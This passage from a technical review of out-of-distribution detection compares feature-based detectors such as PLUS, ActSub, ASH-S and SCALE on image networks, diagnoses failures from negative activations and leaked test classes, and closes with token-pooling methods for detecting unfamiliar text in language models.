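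The score still did better than plain distance on the same sparse features, with a near-OOD AUROC of 78.98% compared with 76.83%. Its far-OOD AUROC was 92.78%, and its average FPR95 over the five test sets was 40.96%, the lowest in the main comparison. On Swin-T, its near-OOD AUROC was lower, at 76.76%, and Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the network's local attention produces less sharply defined class profiles. On DINOv2 features, near-OOD AUROC was 83.23%, though the paper gives no other detector's results on that network.

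Shin and Kim object that the set of active features changes too much from image to image. In their ViT-B/16 autoencoder, two images of the same class had an average overlap of about 0.09, measured as the number of features active in both images divided by the number active in either. With 32 active features per image, two such images share only about five. A mean and covariance over such a shifting set would describe few images well. PLUS avoids the problem by projecting every image onto the same 16 directions, whether or not the corresponding units are active.

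The earlier paper calls the class patterns stable based on averages, which can be stable even if individual images differ widely. Each class uses about 18.8% of the dictionary, or roughly 1,440 features, but a single image activates at most 128, which suggests that images within a class do differ. These differences suggest that the divergence score is noisy for individual images, though it is still meaningful because it also compares every image with a fixed list of features.

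Conventional distance scores are strong competitors to scores built for near-distribution inputs. In a supplementary comparison by Oh and colleagues, Mahalanobis++ averages 81.3% near-OOD AUROC on ViT-B/16, more than two points above their own score. Shin and Kim report 79.87% for the same detector and 81.09% after adding PLUS. The two papers' MSP figures agree almost exactly, so they probably used the same checkpoint but implemented Mahalanobis++ differently. The 1.4-point gap between their Mahalanobis++ results is slightly larger than the 1.2-point gain from PLUS on this network.

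### ActSub: what the classifier uses and what it ignores

PLUS chooses directions from the features of each class. ActSub, short for activation subspaces, chooses them from the weights of the final layer, as described by Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The method uses singular value decomposition, which factors the weight matrix into perpendicular directions $v_i$ in feature space:

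$$W=U\Sigma V^\top$$

Each direction has a singular value, which gives the size of the change in the logits when the features move one unit that way. ActSub calls the $k$ directions with the largest singular values decisive and the rest insignificant. It then splits each feature vector $h$ into two parts:

$$h_{\text{dec}}=\sum_{i\le k}v_iv_i^\top h,\qquad h_{\text{ins}}=h-h_{\text{dec}}$$

It sets $k$ so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images.

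A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 perpendicular directions in feature space leave every logit unchanged. Another direction raises all logits equally, which does not affect the softmax probabilities. Zöngür and colleagues found that in many networks this direction nearly coincides with the one that has the smallest nonzero singular value.

An invented classifier with four features illustrates both uses of the split. Its two logits are simply the first two features.

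| Photograph | Features | Logits | Logits after removing all but the largest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier A | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Terrier B | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Street | 3, 1, 0, 4 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The classifier gives the two terriers the same logits, but keeping only the largest features, as ASH does, makes their logits differ. This happens because terrier B's third feature displaces one that the classifier uses. ActSub avoids this by extracting the decisive part before modifying the features. Both terriers then have the features (3, 1, 0, 0) and the logits (3, 0).

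The street has the same logits as the terriers, so no score computed from the original logits can separate them. But its insignificant part points in a different direction. The last two features are (1, 0) for terrier A, (4, 0) for terrier B and (0, 4) for the street. The cosine similarity of these features is 1 between the terriers and 0 between either terrier and the street.

ActSub applies SCALE to the decisive part and computes the energy score, $S_{\text{dec}}$. For the insignificant part, it averages the cosine similarity to the $N$ most similar images in a random tenth of the training set:

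$$S_{\text{ins}}=-\log\left(1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(h_{\text{ins}},h_{\text{ins}}^{(i)})\right),\qquad S=S_{\text{ins}}^{\lambda}\,S_{\text{dec}}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ controls the influence of the insignificant part.

| Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all features | 81.36 | 59.76 | 96.53 | 16.53 |
| Decisive part | 84.90 | 56.39 | 93.58 | 29.31 |
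| Insignificant part | 67.51 | 76.27 | 92.74 | 29.51 |
| ActSub, both parts | 84.24 | 52.60 | 96.96 | 14.29 |

*Percentages for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, from Zöngür and colleagues.*

The decisive part detects near-OOD images much better than the insignificant part does. The insignificant part adds little for those images, but it detects far-OOD images that the decisive part misses, especially textures. In a separate test, applying SCALE only to the decisive part raised the FPR95 on textures from 12.93% to 43.48%, whereas the insignificant part alone had an FPR95 of 8.53%.

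Zöngür and colleagues argue that the far-OOD result arises because the loss does not constrain insignificant directions. Training aligns features with the known classes, even for OOD images. Directions that do not affect the loss are not aligned this way and may behave like the features of a random network, which still reflect many properties of an image. The comparison is loose, because training changes the earlier layers that produce all the features. Still, far-OOD AUROC was much lower, at 76.34%, when the researchers applied cosine similarity to the decisive part instead.

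The same test suggests that the near-OOD gain does not come from the decisive directions alone. Cosine similarity in those directions had a near-OOD AUROC of 70.18%, far below the 84.90% of SCALE with the energy score. This fits the explanation that removing the insignificant part keeps it from interfering with SCALE.

ActSub depends more on tuning than PLUS does. Zöngür and colleagues choose $\lambda$ on a validation split that includes OOD images, and the chosen values range from 0.5 to 2 across networks. ActSub is also less successful on ViT-B/16, where its best version reached a near-OOD AUROC of 78.45%, compared with 80.09% for Relative Mahalanobis.

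### Low variation overall and within a class

P-OCS, the perturbation method of Huang and colleagues, seems to contradict PLUS because it looks for near-OOD images outside the main directions of ID variation, while PLUS works inside the directions that a class uses most.

P-OCS applies PCA to the features of all ID images together. It keeps the part of a new feature vector that lies in the main directions and randomly rotates and rescales the remainder, $r$. If the matrix $A$ describes that random change, the deviation score after one update is the distance moved:

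$$s=\lVert (A-I)\,r\rVert$$

The part in the main directions does not change, so the score depends only on the remainder, and doubling the remainder doubles the score. If $A$ halves every value, the score is half the remainder's length. P-OCS is therefore similar to ViM and other detectors that measure this length directly.

The experiments do not show that the random change adds anything. Without an update, the formula gives every image a score of zero, so the nearly perfect AUROC that Huang and colleagues report for that case must come from some other score.

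Part of the disagreement concerns whether a detector considers variation over all ID images or within each class. A direction that varies little over all ID images generally varies little within each class too, but a direction can vary little within a class and still vary a lot overall. Suppose ear position is 0 for folded ears and 1 for upright ears, and half of the training images show each type. Its overall standard deviation is about 0.5, so PCA on all images may well count it among the main directions. Among Norfolks, which have folded ears, the standard deviation might be only 0.05. A Norwich with a value of 1 is then 20 standard deviations from the Norfolk average but only one from the overall average, so PLUS could detect the Norwich even though P-OCS would miss it.

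The opposite case is an unfamiliar animal with a marking that no training class has. If the network represents the marking in a direction that barely varies across the training data, the remainder would reveal it. PLUS would miss it if that direction lay outside the 16 it uses. The two approaches can therefore work on different near-OOD images.

Two more results support using class-specific directions. With ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues tested cosine similarity in the directions left over by PCA and found a near-OOD AUROC of only 64.10%. This isn't a direct test of P-OCS, because cosine similarity ignores the remainder's length. ViM does use the length, and adding PLUS to it raised near-OOD AUROC by 5.3 points on ResNet-50 and 2.9 points on ViT-B/16. The class-specific score therefore adds information that ViM doesn't get from the remainder and the logits.

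### Trading far-OOD performance for near-OOD performance

A score designed for near-OOD images can add noise that makes far-OOD images harder to detect. Suppose an existing detector's scores for far-OOD images are on average 3 standard deviations from its scores for ID images, and its scores for near-OOD images are 1 standard deviation away. Suppose $z$ also separates near-OOD images from ID images by 1 standard deviation but cannot detect far-OOD images at all. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, adding half of $z$ to the existing score raises the near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 82.9% and lowers the far-OOD AUROC from 98.3% to 97.1%. Real gains are usually smaller because $z$ is correlated with existing scores.

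With PLUS, this drawback appears mostly on textures. On the transformers, $z$ alone has an AUROC of about 74–78% on textures and about 89% on iNaturalist. Shin and Kim suggest that pure textures have no object structure and so deviate little in the directions of the predicted class. Adding PLUS lowered the AUROC on textures for half of the 18 detectors on both ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The largest loss on any far-OOD set was about 1.8 points. Across all networks, detectors and far-OOD sets, AUROC rose in 321 of 378 cases.

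The best weight depends on the network and the kind of OOD input to be detected. When Shin and Kim varied the weight of $z$ with Mahalanobis++, far-OOD performance usually peaked at a weight of about 0.25. Near-OOD performance levelled off at about 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but kept rising on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B. They fix the weight at 0.5, so a developer who expects mostly far-OOD inputs might do better with a lower weight.

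Combining scores does not remove the trade-off between base detectors. On ConvNeXt-B, GEN with PLUS has an FPR95 of 52.62% on near-OOD images and 37.15% on far-OOD images, while ViM with PLUS has 61.35% on near-OOD images and 20.32% on far-OOD images. The choice between them depends on which kind of input the system will receive.

ActSub has a better trade-off on ResNet-50, where adding the insignificant part lowers near-OOD AUROC by 0.66 points and raises far-OOD AUROC by 3.38 points. The resulting near-OOD AUROC of 84.24% is about three points above the best PLUS combination on that network, although ActSub's tuning on OOD images gives it an advantage. On ViT-B/16, the best PLUS combination is three points ahead of ActSub.

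Near-OOD error is still large. ActSub on ResNet-50 and GEN with PLUS on ConvNeXt-B both have a near-OOD FPR95 of about 53%. The mislabelled images in SSB-hard inflate this figure, but GEN with PLUS still classifies 42.70% of NINCO images as in-distribution.

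## What activation analyses show about failing detectors

When a detector accepts half of the unfamiliar images, its score may not suit the network, the test set may be faulty, or the network may have lost the relevant information before the layer the detector uses. These problems can produce the same error rate but need different remedies. Inspecting the activations helps tell them apart, although finding a difference between ID and OOD activations is much easier than showing that it caused the failure.

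### Does the score suit the network?

ASH keeps only the highest activations of each image, and the ASH-S version also multiplies them by a factor. On ResNet-50, Hassan and colleagues measured an average far-OOD FPR95 of 25.93% for ASH-S, one of the best results in their comparison. On Swin-B, a transformer, the FPR95 was 99.45%, worse than the 95% that random scores would give. The AUROC on Swin-B was 16.52%, so when an OOD image was paired with an in-distribution image, the OOD image got the higher score more than four times out of five. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 83.48%, but a developer without OOD examples would have no reason to reverse it.

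Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) also found this collapse in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The AUROC of ASH-S was 90.25% on ResNet-50 but between 18% and 20% on four transformers. It was also low on two MLP-Mixers, at 33.91% and 19.29%. MLP-Mixers have no attention layers, so attention cannot be the only cause.

Two papers, one by Shin and Kim and one by Oh and colleagues, report results near chance on Swin-T instead of a reversal. They may have used ASH-B, for which Zhao and colleagues found 46.68% on ViT-B/16 and 49.85% on Swin-B.

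### How negative activations upset the score

A ResNet's penultimate features are never negative because they follow a ReLU, but many newer networks allow negative features. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, subtracts each feature vector's mean before applying a learned scale and shift, so positive and negative features largely cancel when a detector adds them up.

ASH-S and SCALE both use the multiplier $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the highest ones. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) points out that $r$ is at least 1 if no feature is negative, but can otherwise take any value, including negative ones. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) plots $r$ for ID and OOD images. It was clearly higher for ID images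 on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B it did not separate the groups and was sometimes higher for OOD images.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a class has the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), so negative values of the last two features count as evidence for it. Each method treats only the largest of the four features as high.

| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3, 2, −2, −2 | 5, −1, 1, −2 |
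| Original logit | 9 | 5 |
| Ratio $r$ | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Logit with SCALE | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Logit with ASH-P (removal only) | 3 | 5 |
| Logit with ASH-S (removal and scaling) | 4.2 | 9.1 |

The in-distribution image has the higher logit at first, and SCALE narrows the relative gap. Keeping only the largest feature gives the out-of-distribution image the higher logit, because this discards the negative features that supported the class and keeps the out-of-distribution image's extreme value.

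Both papers focus on the ratio, but Guglielmo and Masana's results suggest that removal does more damage on several networks. SCALE uses only the ratio and ASH-P uses only removal, so comparing them separates the two effects.

| Backbone | Energy score | SCALE | ASH-P | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 90.42 | 85.44 | 89.68 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 59.05 | 63.24 | 56.18 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 | 60.10 | 31.68 | 32.59 |
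| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 65.22 | 16.89 | 26.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 68.64 | 22.32 | 22.68 |

*AUROC in percent for networks trained on ImageNet, from Guglielmo and Masana.*

On ViT-B/16, SCALE scores four points lower than the plain energy score, and ASH-P scores fifty points lower. The ratio alone can also do serious harm. In Hassan and colleagues' Swin-B tests, SCALE's AUROC was 28.54%, compared with 62.45% for the energy score.

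### How well researchers have tested the causes

Hassan and colleagues partly blame layer normalisation for the failures, citing Sun and colleagues' argument about mismatched training statistics. That argument applies to batch normalisation but not to layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each input. *CORE* (2026) instead argues that ASH fails because it assumes sparse activations, while layer normalisation spreads them out.

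Layer normalisation alone does not determine whether ASH works. Zhao and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. This model has the same layer normalisation as the ImageNet version, and ASH-S reached an AUROC of 91.06% on it, though ASH-S still made detection worse than the energy score, which reached 97.22%. EfficientNet-B0 uses batch normalisation, yet ASH-S is close to chance on it.

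GELU and SiLU, which replace ReLU in many newer networks, let small negative values through. To test the activation function more directly, Hassan and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in this function.

| ID data | ReLU | SiLU | GELU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.83 | 21.01 | 16.77 | 23.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.50 | 54.57 | 51.72 | 59.40 |

*FPR95 of ASH-S in percent, from Hassan and colleagues; lower is better.*

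GELU slightly improved ASH-S. Even tanh, whose outputs can fall to −1, raised the FPR95 by only one to five points. So in a small convolutional network, neither GELU nor negative activations are enough on their own to cause a collapse, though either could contribute in a larger network.

The name of the architecture also doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will work. For ASH-S on ConvNeXt-B, Hassan and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 85.96%, whereas Guglielmo and Masana report 26.86%. Different test sets probably explain little of this gap, since Hassan and colleagues found 70.63% even on near-OOD images. The energy score's AUROC also differs between the papers (87.33% against 59.36%), which suggests they used different checkpoints.

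To test the role of negative activations, Kim and colleagues replaced every feature with its absolute value when computing the ratio $r$, and changed nothing else. In the example, this gives ratios of 3 for the ID image and 1.8 for the OOD image, and SCALE's logits become 181 and 30. On ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, the corrected ratio was higher for ID images than for OOD images, as intended, and detection improved.

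The correction also improved detection on two other transformers, BEiTv2-B and DeiT3-B, but the ratio does not explain why. After correction, the ratios of ID and OOD images nearly coincided on BEiTv2-B and looked less separated than before on DeiT3-B. Better detection therefore doesn't prove that the explanation behind a correction is right.

Guglielmo and Masana changed the activations more drastically. Their detector, RAS, sorts an image's features and replaces the highest with the average highest value over ID images, the second highest with the average second highest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values, arranged differently over the units, so the mean, the norm and the ratio are identical for all images and cannot separate ID from OOD.

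RAS still reached an AUROC of 81.48% on ViT-B/16, nine points above the energy score on the original features. On this network, knowing which units respond most strongly helps detection, but the sizes of the responses make the energy score less reliable. On ResNet-50, RAS reached 86.55%, below SCALE's 90.42%, so the sizes are useful there.

A developer can check part of this with ID images alone. If many features are negative or $r$ often falls below 1, the reasoning behind ASH-S and SCALE does not apply. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the reasoning holds. Xu and colleagues' argument for scaling assumes that ID activations have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than OOD activations, but Guglielmo and Masana found this false in three of four standard setups, all with non-negative features. Given this result, ASH-P should beat SCALE over a wide range of settings, but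 it did so only on CIFAR-10. A detector may therefore work even when its assumptions fail, though a failed assumption is a good reason to test it.

### Is the test fair?

The choice of test images can also make a detector look bad. ImageNet-O contains only images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The MSP scores high-confidence inputs as in-distribution, so it has to fail when used with the network that selected the images.

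The results of Hassan and colleagues fit this account. With ResNet-50, the MSP accepted 100% of ImageNet-O images and had an AUROC of 28.62%, so it usually scored them as more familiar than real ImageNet images. Its AUROC was 55.51% with Swin-B and 52.20% with ConvNeXt-B, neither of which was used to select the images. Detection was still poor, since images that fool one network often fool others, but the ranking was no longer reversed.

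Zhao and colleagues measured how much features of different sizes contributed to ResNet-50's largest logit, then averaged these contributions over each dataset to get one vector per dataset. The vector for ImageNet-O was 91% as long as the one for ImageNet and pointed in almost the same direction. The vector for the plants in iNaturalist was only 48% as long. The features in ImageNet-O images therefore support the predicted class nearly as strongly as those in ImageNet images do.

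Including ImageNet-O in an average can change which detector looks best. With ResNet-50, KNN, which ignores the logits, had an AUROC of 81.19% on ImageNet-O. KNN averages 72.5% over SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O, and the MSP averages 60.2%. Without ImageNet-O, KNN averages 68.1% and the MSP 76.0%.

### A training class in the OOD set

A more serious mistake is to test a detector on a class that the network has already learned. *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a single-author preprint from 2026, describes such a case in a collection of scanned documents. The detector disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate positions to each other, and measured how the network's output changed. Its AUROC was 32.6% with memos as the OOD class.

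Memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's ID reference examples. The detector therefore scored them correctly as ID, but the evaluation counted this as an error. The network was then retrained without memos in its training data.

| Setup | Attention-head detector | Mahalanobis | KNN | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in training and reference data | 32.6 | 55.5 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
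| Memos removed, network retrained | 91.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 98.5 |

*AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, from Decodable but Not Detectable.*

The oracle learns from labelled OOD examples, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. In the faulty test, it separated memos perfectly because the network had learned to tell them from other documents, while the ordinary detectors did very poorly. The paper's diagnostic is based on this combination. It flags a test if the oracle's AUROC is at least 95% and the Mahalanobis distance and KNN both score below 65%.

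A new class that is hard to detect usually produces a different pattern. In a test with newsgroup posts, the three ordinary detectors had AUROCs between 51% and 60% on an unseen group about Macintosh hardware. The oracle's AUROC was only 88.2%, so the diagnostic correctly did not flag a problem.

In 52 image tests with known answers, the diagnostic caught 18 of the 20 that contained a leaked class and wrongly flagged one of the 32 clean ones. The most convincing evidence comes from pairs of tests with the same network and the same OOD class. The better of the two detectors had an AUROC between 25% and 78% when the reference data included that class, and between 81% and 100% after the class was removed. Nothing else changed, so the reference data must have caused the difference.

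The diagnostic flagged one of 24 standard pairings of ID and OOD image sets. In that pairing, a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 was the OOD set. The oracle reached 95.3% and the better detector 63.5%. The author considers this a false alarm that arose because the two sets are hard to separate. Taking OOD images from a different dataset, as is usual, therefore does not seem to create this kind of leak.

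The validation is fairly narrow. All 52 tests use the same four networks. The 95% confidence interval for the share of leaks caught is 70% to 97%. On the original documents, the version that uses the network's embeddings raised an alarm in only two of five runs. The audit did not include ImageNet.

A test can pass the audit and still be unfair in other ways. One pairing used CIFAR-10 as ID and STL-10 as OOD, although the two share nine of their ten classes. Most STL-10 images therefore show familiar objects, but the diagnostic did not flag the pairing because the images come from another source and are not in the reference data. Finding such cases requires comparing the class lists and looking at the images, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for NINCO.

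An AUROC far below 50% can thus come from a reversed score or a leaked class. Running other detectors on the same inputs helps to distinguish the two. On Swin-B, GEN had a far-OOD AUROC of 86.91% and ASH-S had 16.52% on the same images, so the problem was the ASH-S score. In the test with leaked memos, every detector that used only ID data did badly.

### In which layer does the difference appear?

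If the score is suitable and the test is fair, the information may be present in earlier layers but missing from the last one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAID, a detector that allows earlier layers to be compared with the last. SAID trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each of several layers and stores the average vector of feature activations for each class and layer.

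For a new image with predicted class $\hat c$, SAID computes the cosine similarity between the image's code $z_l$ and the class average $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ at each layer $l$. The familiarity score is the average over the set of layers $L$:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

Which layer best separates ID from OOD images depends on the kind of OOD image. On ViT-B/16, NINCO was easiest to separate at the last layer and Textures at an earlier one. This makes sense because a new kind of animal differs from familiar ones mainly in its high-level features, whereas a plain texture already produces unusual activations in a layer that responds to simple patterns.

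The most useful layer also differed between two sets of altered ImageNet photographs. Artistic renditions were easiest to separate from in-distribution images at the last layer, and digitally corrupted photographs were easiest to separate earlier in the network. Karmacharya and colleagues count both sets as OOD, although the usual definition excludes covariate shift, in which an image's appearance changes but its class does not. A detector that uses early layers will therefore tend to reject a blurred photograph of a dog, which the developer may not want.

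Adding earlier layers to the last one improved SAID on every dataset tested with ViT-B/16. It also helped KNN but made Relative Mahalanobis worse in some cases. The extra information in earlier layers is therefore not specific to sparse autoencoders, though not every score benefits from it.

| Backbone | Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures | Average, 8 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | SAID | 72.6 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
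| ViT-B/16 | Relative Mahalanobis | 72.6 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Maximum logit | 64.2 | 72.4 | 83.7 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SAID | 64.3 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Relative Mahalanobis | 71.1 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Maximum logit | 72.5 | 80.4 | 88.4 | 87.2 |

*AUROC in percent for networks trained on ImageNet, from Karmacharya and colleagues.*

SAID has the best average AUROC on both networks, but the average includes handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images, which are very unlike ImageNet photographs. With ViT-B/16, SAID only matches Relative Mahalanobis on the two near-OOD sets. With ResNet-50 it does worse, with an AUROC of 64.3% on SSB-hard compared with 72.5% for the maximum logit.

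This weakness has two plausible causes. One is dilution, as with MaSF. If an unfamiliar breed lowers the similarity by 0.2 at the last of four layers and nowhere else, the average falls by only 0.05. But adding layers helped even on NINCO with ViT-B/16, so dilution is not always a problem. The other is that cosine similarity ignores how strongly the features respond overall. Guan and colleagues found this strength informative on ResNet-50, and the maximum logit uses it. Comparing SAID's layers one by one on ResNet-50, with and without the strength of the code, would help decide between the two explanations.

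### Which concepts does the network detect?

The features of a sparse autoencoder are meant to correspond to recognisable concepts, so they might also show what the network mistakes an unfamiliar image for. Karmacharya and colleagues collected the training images that activate each feature most strongly and gave them to GPT-5.5, a model that accepts both images and text. It summarised what the images had in common in a short label, such as "spiders on a spider web". (The paper gives both 25 and nine as the number of images per feature.)

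They then took 200 ID images from 40 classes, 200 OOD images from new classes and 200 altered images of familiar classes. For each image, they looked up the labels of the three most active features in each layer and asked GPT-5.5 whether each label fitted the image. Labels fitted ID images more often than images in either other group, and the gap was larger in later layers. They plot these rates but don't list the values. With 200 images per group, the share of images with at least one fitting label has a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points.

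The same model wrote and judged the labels, so it may repeat its own mistakes. It was also instructed to reject a label only if the label clearly did not apply. It therefore probably accepted many doubtful labels in every group, which could hide part of the real difference between the groups.

A mismatch can also come from the label instead of the feature. Suppose a feature responds to thin lines radiating from a centre, but its strongest examples in ImageNet all show spider webs, so it gets the overly narrow label "spider webs". If the feature then responds to a bicycle wheel, the judge records a mismatch, although the wheel contains the pattern the feature detects. For this reason alone, labels based on ID images will tend to fit ID images better than OOD images. A fairer check would ask people to use the label to predict which new ID and OOD images activate the feature.

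Even an accurate label doesn't establish which layer a mismatch started in. Karmacharya and colleagues note that a mismatch in a late layer may result from a difference that arose earlier, and they describe their analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

### Misleading plots and measures

Researchers often support claims about activations with two-dimensional plots made by t-SNE or UMAP. These methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together, but they cannot preserve all the distances between points with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Two groups that overlap in the plot may be easy to separate in the full space, and the size of a gap between groups in the plot is a poor measure of how far apart they are in that space.

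Karmacharya and colleagues use a UMAP plot to show that corrupted photographs overlap with ordinary ones in the last layer of ViT-B/16 but form separate clusters in layers 4 and 7. The AUROC at each layer is better evidence, and here it agrees with the plot. Hassan and colleagues use t-SNE to argue that adding the spread within each channel to the mean separates ID from OOD images on Swin-B. The rise in KNN's AUROC from 86.96% to 91.59% supports this more directly.

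Numerical measures of separation can also be misleading. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) compared four measures of how far apart a network keeps its classes, using normally trained networks, untrained networks and networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. A sensible measure should give the normally trained networks the highest values, but only one of the four did so consistently. The others, including a distance between activations and a comparison of softmax outputs, sometimes gave an untrained network a higher value than a trained one.

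The successful measure records which products of a weight and an activation are unusually large for each class. For InceptionV3, a convolutional network, it gave a separation of 0.008 before training, 0.012 after training on shuffled labels and 0.365 after normal training. On artistic renditions of the same classes, the separation in the normally trained network fell to 0.064. These numbers measure the separation between classes, not how well a detector would work. But the comparison with an untrained network is a useful control for any activation analysis, because a pattern that is just as strong before training is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

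### Testing a cause by changing the activations

OOD images usually differ from ID images in many activations, and most of these differences may have no effect on the score. To show that a difference affects the score, researchers have to change it, keep everything else fixed and see whether the score changes. Kim and colleagues tested the ratio this way, and *Decodable but Not Detectable* tested the reference data.

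Researchers can test the effect of a labelled concept without retraining the network. Suppose SAID accepts a picture of a bicycle wheel that the classifier labels as a spider web, and the feature labelled "spider webs" is highly active. Setting this feature to zero in the code and recomputing the cosine similarity would show how much SAID's score depends on it. A researcher could also test whether the feature affects the classifier by subtracting its contribution from the layer's activations and running the remaining layers. If the network then stops predicting "spider web", the feature helped to cause the mistake.

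Such a test needs a control, because removing anything from the activations can disturb a network. The researcher should remove other features of similar strength and check that removing them has less effect. The result would still apply only to the images tested, and a large effect would not prove that the label describes the feature correctly.

Kim and colleagues' second measure would be a good candidate for this kind of test. They add up the terms that raise the largest logit and the terms that lower it, then compute the lowering terms' share of the total. In the earlier example with four features, the share is 0 for the ID image and 2/9 for the OOD image. They subtract a multiple of this share from SCALE's ratio. OOD images tended to have a higher share on every network the researchers examined, but this correlation does not show that the opposing terms caused the original failures.

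### One failure, question by question

The failure of ASH-S on Swin-B shows how these checks fit together.

The score's assumption does not hold for Swin-B. The model has many negative features, and Kim and colleagues' plots show that the ratio behind the multiplier does not separate ID from OOD images. These findings alone would justify looking for another detector.

GEN did well on the same far-OOD images, so the test does not explain the reversal. Mislabelled images cannot explain it either, because ASH-S had an AUROC of 20.20% on NINCO, where people checked every image, while KNN had 82.36%.

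The last layer contains enough information to do much better, since KNN reached a far-OOD AUROC of 86.96% using the same pooled features that ASH-S modifies. Earlier layers might add useful information.

Concept labels might show what the most active features respond to, but they could not explain why one score succeeds and another fails on the same features.

Capping only the highest features, as ReAct does, raised the energy score's AUROC on Swin-B from 62.45% to 85.45%. The highest activations therefore make the energy score less accurate on this network, and ASH-S keeps only those. To test whether discarding negative features also hurts ASH-S, a researcher could keep the features with the largest absolute values instead. If the AUROC then rose well above 16.52%, the lost negative features would partly explain the failure. A developer who only needs a working detector can use KNN with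 the mean and spread of each channel.

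## Combining scores over tokens in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In every layer, it computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for each token. A detector that uses one layer therefore has 10,000 vectors to combine for a 10,000-token text, and this number varies with the length of the text.

Text detectors either identify OOD text or identify a particular property, such as harmfulness, including in text unlike their training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of these two tasks can differ. The paper's safety classifier flagged none of a set of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, but combining it with an OOD score raised the rate to 98.4%. The Swahili text was OOD, but every flag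 was a false alarm about harm. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the OOD score's reference data cut the rate to 7.6%.

### Measuring how far a text is from the training data

The usual way to detect OOD text is to average the hidden states $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of its tokens and compute the Mahalanobis distance from the average training text:

$$\bar z=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_j,\qquad D^2=(\bar z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar z-\mu)$$

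*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this for prompts sent to a chatbot, and flags a prompt that is far from both the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt. Other detectors use only the last token's hidden state, or take the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) adapts Mahalanobis distance to voice assistants that have only a few examples of each kind of request. It uses shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix.

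Averaging token vectors can hide an anomaly completely. In a toy example from *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average about (0, 0), although no OOD token is close to any ID token.

Their detector replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives more weight to tokens that score highly in a learned direction $w$:

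$$s_w=\sum_j a_j\,w^\top z_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta w^\top z_i}}$$

The pooled value is the mean when $\beta=0$ and approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. In the toy example with $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the ID tokens score 2 and −2, giving a pooled value of 1.93, while both OOD tokens score 0, giving a pooled value of 0. The detector learns many such directions from ID text. For each direction, it compares the text's pooled value with the pooled value over all training tokens, then sums the squared differences across directions.

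Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles.

| OOD text | Mean, AUROC | Mean, FPR95 | Attention, AUROC | Attention, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 68.95 | 92.16 | 97.48 | 12.88 |
| News from 38 publishers | 86.40 | 64.02 | 98.54 | 5.78 |
| Reddit posts | 98.64 | 2.43 | 99.88 | 0.00 |
| Casual dialogues | 99.77 | 0.17 | 99.76 | 0.00 |

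*Percentages for the Mahalanobis distance with mean pooling and for attention pooling, from Hofmann and colleagues.*

As with images, the simple score works well on clearly different inputs and poorly on similar ones. But the difference here is mainly in source and style, so news from another publisher is not near-OOD in the sense of belonging to a new but similar class.

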